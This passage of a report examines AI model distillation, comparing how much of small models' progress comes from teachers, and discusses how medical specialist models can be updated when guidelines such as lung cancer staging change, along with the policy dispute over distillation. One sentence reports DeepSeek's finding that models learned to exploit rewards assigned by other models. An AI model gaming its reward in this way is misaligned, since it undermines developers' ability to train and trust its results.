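The Qwen family suggests what could let a model surpass its teacher. Models of one generation have written and cleaned training text for the next at least twice, and the later models were better. The flagship Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, had teachers weaker than itself. QwQ-32B wrote the solutions that started its reasoning training, and people checked the answers where QwQ-32B kept failing. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers then raised the flagship model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1 per cent in 170 steps. The new ingredients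 were more real text, a larger network and a verifier. A compute cap would rule out the larger network but not the other two.

Some developers now use a model's own earlier version as its teacher. Hugging Face gives three examples:

- The developers of GLM-5, a Chinese general model, train it in several stages and then distil from an earlier checkpoint to restore skills that the later stages damaged.
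- Thinking Machines Lab does the same after fine-tuning on new subject matter, so that the student keeps the new knowledge and gets its old behaviour back.
- Cursor, which makes programming tools, puts a hint in the model's prompt and trains the model without the hint to match the model with it.

The second could let a hospital fine-tune its specialist on notes about a new drug, then restore the model's conversational ability using last year's copy of it, with no outside teacher. The third needs someone who knows what hint to give, which in medicine means a doctor.

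These methods work best when something other than the student judges correctness. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning depended heavily on a reliable reward, and that models learned to exploit rewards assigned by other models. For tasks without a dependable check, it used human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred training steps. A chain of student models in medicine has the same problem, because an answer key misses many of the false reasoning steps that Jiang and colleagues found.

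### The teacher's share of small models' progress

Small models improve every year at a fixed amount of compute. A cap on teachers would largely end this improvement if most of it comes from better teachers, but would matter less if it comes from better methods and data.

The usual estimates don't separate the teacher's contribution from improvements in training methods. The threefold yearly saving in compute that Scher and colleagues cite compares a model's capability with the compute used to train that model alone, so it counts any gain from a teacher as a better method. Epoch AI's figure for phi-4 does isolate the teacher's part, but it measures the compute used to generate the text, not how much the text improved the student.

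The Qwen reports allow a rough attempt. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists which base models of the two generations perform about equally well. The usual estimate gives their training compute, with 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 and 36 trillion for Qwen3:

| Qwen3 base | FLOP | Comparable Qwen2.5 base | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 8.6 × 10^23 | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 |
| 8 billion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 |
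| 32 billion | 6.9 × 10^24 | 72 billion | 7.8 × 10^24 |

The newer models are about half the size but took almost the same compute to train, because they trained on twice as much text. By this measure, the base models hardly improved per FLOP between the two generations, although the Qwen3 models were somewhat better at science and programming.

The finished models are another matter. Here are the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose bases took similar compute:

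| Test | Qwen2.5 14B (%) | Qwen3 8B, reasoning off (%) | Qwen3 8B, reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.2 | 29.1 | 76.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 45.5 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 80.0 | 79.5 | 87.5 |

Almost all of the progress appears only when Qwen3 8B reasons at length, which takes more computation with each use. It learned to reason that way by distillation from larger models. With reasoning off, it is no better than its predecessor on the general knowledge tests and worse on science questions.

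Even so, reinforcement learning could have produced part of the gain without the teacher, and DeepSeek's experiment on the 32-billion-parameter base gives an idea of how much. Reinforcement learning produced 28 of the 54 points that separate the chat version from the distilled student on AIME, or about half, along with 72 per cent of the gain on MATH-500 and 44 per cent on GPQA Diamond. So in early 2025 the teacher's share of this one improvement was somewhere between a quarter and a little over half. The estimate is crude because two companies ran the tests and the base had already learned from larger models. Better reinforcement learning since then has probably reduced the teacher's share on easier problems.

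AlphaMed suggests that the teacher's contribution to medical exam performance could be close to zero, at least for the medical stage of training. No comparable experiment exists for open consultations, where KMed-31B improved most and there is no answer key. None of these projects started from a base model known to be free of larger models' text, so the contribution of such text during pretraining remains unmeasured.

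## What happens when the teacher is withdrawn or stops being updated

AlphaMed did well on medical exams without training on a teacher's reasoning traces, but exams mostly cover settled knowledge. Doctors also need a specialist model to stay current when treatments change, and the methods for updating such a model differ in how much they depend on a stronger one.

The American staging manual for lung cancer, for example, changed in January 2025. A cancer's stage summarises how far it has spread and helps doctors choose a treatment. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind m1) describes how the change affects a patient with a 3.5-centimetre tumour in one lung, cancer in several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, and no cancer elsewhere. The old manual put this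 patient at stage IIIA, and doctors could offer drug treatment followed by surgery. The new one separates patients with one affected group of nodes from those with several. This patient is now at stage IIIB, and doctors commonly use chemotherapy and radiotherapy instead of operating. A specialist trained on a teacher's 2024 traces could recommend an operation that is unlikely to help.

### How quickly medical knowledge goes out of date

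Guidelines go out of date at very different speeds. *MedGUIDE* (2025), a test of treatment decisions, bases its questions on guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. Huang and colleagues had experts compare questions based on the 2024 guidelines with the latest versions, which were about two years newer. For liver cancer, 92.2 per cent of the questions still matched, but for the main type of lung cancer only 43.8 per cent did. If the rate were steady, about 4 per cent of the liver cancer answers and a third of the lung cancer answers would go out of date each year.

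Small models are also more likely than large ones to give advice that a newer guideline has replaced. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. Each question offers the current advice, the old advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

| Model | Chose current advice (%) | Chose old advice (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
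|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7 | 15.6 | 24.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1 | 25.0 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 5.6 |

MedGemma 27B looks worse than the 4-billion-parameter version only because it declined to answer so often. When it chose one of the four pieces of advice, it was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the smaller model and 80 per cent for GPT-5.

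Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that models learn new findings less well because fewer documents mention them. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) supports this with evidence from one model, OLMo 2, whose public training data mentions older medical reviews more often than recent ones. A teacher's knowledge is therefore already somewhat out of date at release.

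Vladika and colleagues also tested eight models on 512 questions for which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict. Between 32 and 41 per cent of the answers matched the old verdict. A model guessing at random among the three possible verdicts would pick the old one a third of the time, so this is weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than it sounds.

Even the newest general models aren't reliably up to date. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 matched 82.1 per cent of the old lung cancer answers in *MedGUIDE*. If only 43.8 per cent of those answers are still valid, GPT-5.4 must have given outdated advice on at least 38 per cent of the questions. New traces from a newer teacher can therefore repeat outdated advice unless the developers give the teacher the new guideline.

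### Giving the specialist the new document

The simplest remedy is *retrieval*, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the question. The hospital needs a current library and a search program, but no teacher or retraining.

Retrieval works only if the specialist can apply the text it retrieves. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested this with 1,709 changes in clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant text of the new guideline, then asked for a current recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether each model identified the change, gave clinically correct advice and applied every part of the revision.

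| Model | Noticed the change (%) | Clinically correct (%) | Applied it fully (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| MedGemma 4B | 88.9 | 81.9 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

Even when it had the right passage, Qwen3-4B gave clinically wrong advice about one time in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about one time in twelve. Typical mistakes were leaving out a condition that decides who should get a treatment, or stating a recommendation too strongly. In the lung cancer case, a model's answer might mention that the staging rules had changed but omit that the new stage applies only when several groups of nodes are affected.

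Two doctors checked 300 of the responses. They judged that 144 hadn't fully applied the change and that 61 of those were clinically wrong. The comparison between companies is less certain because GPT-5 helped build the test and graded OpenAI's newer models.

Telling Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence first raised its clinically correct answers slightly, from 80.2 to 82.6 per cent, but any difference in how many changes it applied in full was within the margin of error. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, was correct only 2.8 percentage points more often than Qwen3-4B, so a somewhat larger specialist wouldn't solve the problem.

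Retrieval can make a model less consistent. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), retrieval alone raised the rate at which Llama 3 8B contradicted itself from 45 to 70 per cent. The rate fell to 26 per cent when the researchers also trained the model to prefer current advice to outdated advice. They wrote the outdated advice by hand, which shows that doctors can produce this kind of training data without a teacher model, but real superseded guidelines may be harder for models to reject.

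Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two research tools. One raised its accuracy on current advice from 79.7 to 85.3 per cent, while the other lowered it to 76.6. In one failure, the model found the correct guideline along with documents that conflicted with it. A hospital would probably do better with a small library that someone keeps clear of old guidelines than with an open web search.

### Changing the specialist itself

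Developers can also continue a model's pretraining on recent text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this without a teacher, training six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages collected after each model's original training data ended. Five of the six models improved on questions about recent news, and average scores on thirteen general tests hardly changed.

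The gains varied a lot between models. On true-or-false questions about recent events, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 improved by 12.2 points and Llama 3.1 8B by only 1.9. Models that had already trained on more text per parameter generally learned less, so specialists built on heavily trained small models may also gain less. Training on 6 billion tokens of carefully selected text worked about as well as training on 40 billion tokens of broader text. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the smaller set takes about 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/350 of the draft treaty's post-training limit.

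Medical updates may cause more forgetting than these news updates did. Öncel and colleagues attribute the good retention partly to web pages that the models had probably seen before, which reinforced what they had already learned. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *MedCL-Bench* that models fine-tuned on one biomedical task after another became worse at the earlier tasks. A hospital that fine-tunes its specialist model on every new guideline should therefore mix in older material that is still correct.

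*Knowledge editing* aims to change a single fact in a model without changing anything else. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports that edits to medical facts typically succeeded less than half the time and often damaged other facts. A new staging rule is especially hard to edit in because the edit must change the stage for some patients with affected lymph nodes but not for others.

Fine-tuning on the guidelines themselves hasn't worked much better. *MedGUIDE* reports mostly marginal gains from fine-tuning models on 55 NCCN decision trees. *FineTuneBench* (2024) found that commercial fine-tuning services scored only 19 per cent on average at replacing existing knowledge, such as outdated medical guidelines, though the services and models it tested are now old.

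Having a teacher turn the guidelines into patient cases looks more promising. Huang and colleagues, most of whom work for the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare, tested whether Qwen3-4B accepted current NCCN recommendations and collected the ones it rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote 2,530 training items that contrasted the current advice with the student's mistaken alternatives. In the best format, several patients shared one list of possible answers, so the student had to learn which differences between patients mattered.

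They compared this with other remedies on 1,992 cancer staging cases from an American registry, and used HealthBench Professional to check whether the model had become worse at other medical conversations.

| Qwen3-4B after | Correct stage (%) | Correct stage and reasoning (%) | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6 | 50.7 | 24.7 |
| Fine-tuning on patients with shared answers | 64.8 | 59.6 | 26.3 |
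| Fine-tuning on short-answer questions | 62.7 | 52.1 | 25.3 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6 | 47.2 | 17.7 |
| Editing with RECIPE | 63.8 | 49.2 | 9.9 |
| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9 | 48.0 | 8.7 |

Fine-tuning on the teacher's cases gave the best results on all three measures, and the updated model scored about the same on staging as GPT-5.4, which scored 65.1 per cent. Editing with RECIPE almost matched fine-tuning on staging but ruined the model's performance in ordinary medical conversations.

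However, the staging gain is weak evidence that the student learned what had changed. Only about 50 cases (2.5 per cent) would have a different answer under an earlier staging rule. Accuracy on those cases rose from 56 to 62 per cent, or three more patients staged correctly, so most of the improvement must have come from getting better at staging in general. The experiment also used only one teacher, so it is unclear whether an older model or a group of doctors would have written equally useful cases.

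On this evidence, retrieval, preference training and continued pretraining mainly need documents and people who can judge them. A strong teacher is most useful for turning a guideline into many realistic cases, which doctors could also do, though more slowly.

### Losing access to a commercial teacher

Developers already lose access to teachers without a cap. Stanford's Alpaca, an early student model, was trained on 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. OpenAI shut down that teacher in January 2024, but the examples stayed online. Under a cap, companies might keep old models running longer because they would have no successors to sell. But a cap wouldn't require them to, and they could still withdraw a model that loses money.

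A provider can also keep a teacher running but withhold its reasoning traces. According to eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* (2026), companies now guard traces more closely than answers because traces reveal more about how a model works through a problem. Florian Tramèr, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, compares training without traces to learning mathematics from a book that prints only the final answers. Consistent with this, Ferrazzi and colleagues' student got slightly worse when trained on answers alone. Medical developers can avoid the problem by using an open teacher such as DeepSeek-R1.

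Commercial terms of service also commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the output. A hospital might reasonably argue that a lung cancer model doesn't compete with a general chatbot, but a university's lawyers might still prefer an open teacher to avoid a dispute with the provider.

These restrictions became the subject of a political dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude in unauthorised "distillation attacks". *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, gives Anthropic's figures as 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity.

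The American government largely took the companies' side. In April, the White House warned in a memorandum of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese organisations, and a House committee advanced a bill that proposes sanctions. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled the model from Anthropic's Fable, which Moonshot denies. Kratsios has also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models, so the government's stated objection is to unauthorised use.

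Sokhansanj argues that distillation isn't theft of a model, because the distiller never obtains its weights or code. American copyright law doesn't protect AI-written text without enough human authorship, and trade secret law is a poor fit for answers that any customer can get. Breaking the terms of service isn't usually a computer crime, though getting around a block on access might be. He recommends that governments help companies protect access to their models, and that they study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities before restricting it further.

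He suspects it may add little, since DeepSeek made relatively few exchanges with Claude but still built one of China's strongest models. That inference is shaky because the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. The m1 student, for example, gained 9.5 points on MedQA from only 1,000 traces. But Anthropic's figures don't show how much any of the three companies' models improved.

More than 60 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. eWeek notes that Anthropic didn't sign and that many signatories sell products that benefit from looser rules. Critics point out that OpenAI and Anthropic face lawsuits for training on copyrighted work.

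The dispute could affect medical developers even if they never use a closed teacher. KMed-31B, for example, was trained partly on output from Kimi-K3, the model at the centre of Kratsios's allegation. If governments restricted models they believed were made by unauthorised distillation, medical developers could lose some of their best open teachers. A hospital that had already downloaded the weights could still run the model, but perhaps not legally. Sokhansanj argues more generally that badly aimed rules could keep legitimate open models off the market.

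### If the teacher still runs but is frozen

If a cap had stopped the training of larger models at the end of 2024, just before the lung cancer rules changed, the hospital's old teacher would still run, but its training data would not include the new rules. The draft treaty would produce roughly this situation.

The hospital can give the teacher the new staging table and ask it to invent patients, each with the old stage, the new stage and the reason for the difference. The tumour, the lymph nodes and any distant spread determine the stage, so a short program can check every answer. A program can't check the choice of treatment as reliably, so doctors would have to review it. In Huang and colleagues' study, reviewers checked samples of a tenth of the items, and the team revised its instructions after each round. In the final check, 94.8 per cent passed.

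Computation wouldn't be an obstacle. Their best training set has 1.66 million tokens, and training a 4-billion-parameter model on it for three passes takes about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP. One A100 at its rated speed would finish in under seven minutes.

A frozen teacher would probably become less useful as medicine moved further from its training data. It could read about a new class of drugs, but it would not have learned from the thousands of papers behind them. An experiment by Zeng and colleagues offers slight evidence of such a decline. Qwen3-4B was a little less likely to apply a revision in full when more years separated the two guidelines. Long recommendations caused more trouble than the gap in years, so the hospital should split a new guideline into short pieces before giving it to the teacher.

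If the hospital has the teacher's weights, it could update the teacher's knowledge by training it further on new medical text. For a teacher with 37 billion active parameters, training on 6 billion tokens would take about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the draft treaty's post-training limit. Öncel and colleagues' results make such an update plausible, but their largest model had only 8 billion parameters and they tested it on news.

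### If only the archive remains

If the teacher is withdrawn, the hospital can still train a new student on the traces it has saved, but many of them will contain outdated medical guidance. If they go out of date at the same rate as the *MedGUIDE* questions, about 5,600 of 10,000 lung cancer traces would be outdated after two years, compared with about 800 of 10,000 liver cancer traces.

The staging errors are fairly easy to repair. A program can find patients with several affected groups of nodes and change their stage, as long as the original case recorded the nodes in enough detail. Doctors would also have to rewrite or delete the explanations, because the traces would still contain reasoning for stage IIIA and perhaps for surgery. If each case took 15 minutes, replacing all 2,530 of Huang and colleagues' items would take about 630 hours, or 16 weeks of full-time work for one doctor. A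 large hospital could afford that, but not for every cancer and every revision.

The hospital could avoid some of this work by pairing the specialist with the current guideline and training it to prefer new advice to old, as Wu and colleagues did. It could also retrain the specialist on the correct part of the archive, so that it doesn't forget other cancers while learning the new rule. The specialist shouldn't write the replacement traces itself, given the false steps that Jiang and colleagues found.

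The age of the archive may matter less outside medicine. Ether0's programs for counting atoms remain valid when new papers appear, and an astronomy developer can use a fairly small open model to write questions about new papers, as de Haan did.

### If the teacher and its output are deleted

Deleting the teacher doesn't remove what a trained specialist model has learned. The hospital can keep using its lung cancer model, look up the new staging table and continue training on recent literature. But it can no longer use the old traces to refresh what the model has learned or to train a replacement on a better base model.

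A replacement would have to learn from doctors' cases and answer keys. AlphaMed suggests that this could work for exam questions. For staging, the program that applies the new table could supply the reward. Training is less likely to work for explaining why one patient should have radiotherapy and another an operation, because no program can reliably reward a good explanation.

This assumes that the hospital may keep its base model. If the law also required people to delete models that had learned from the teacher, it could remove many of today's small base models, because larger models helped write their training text. The hospital could then lose its base model as well as its cancer traces.

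### If a supervised successor is allowed

A government might instead allow one newer teacher under supervision, for example to write training cases for approved medical projects. The draft treaty would probably not permit this.

In Zeng and colleagues' results, GPT-5.6 Sol gave clinically wrong advice in 8.4 per cent of cases when given the new guideline, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 15.9 per cent. This suggests that a better teacher, such as the successor, could roughly halve the mistakes that doctors have to find in its training cases. Nobody has trained the same student on updates from both kinds of teacher, so it is unknown how much better the finished specialist would be.

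The successor would still need the current documents, since GPT-5.4 gave outdated answers about lung cancer despite its recent training date. For the staging change, the successor would add little to what an old teacher, the new table and a checking program can already do. It would be more useful for a patient who meets the new rule but also has failing kidneys, because doctors must then combine several guidelines and a table can't determine the treatment.
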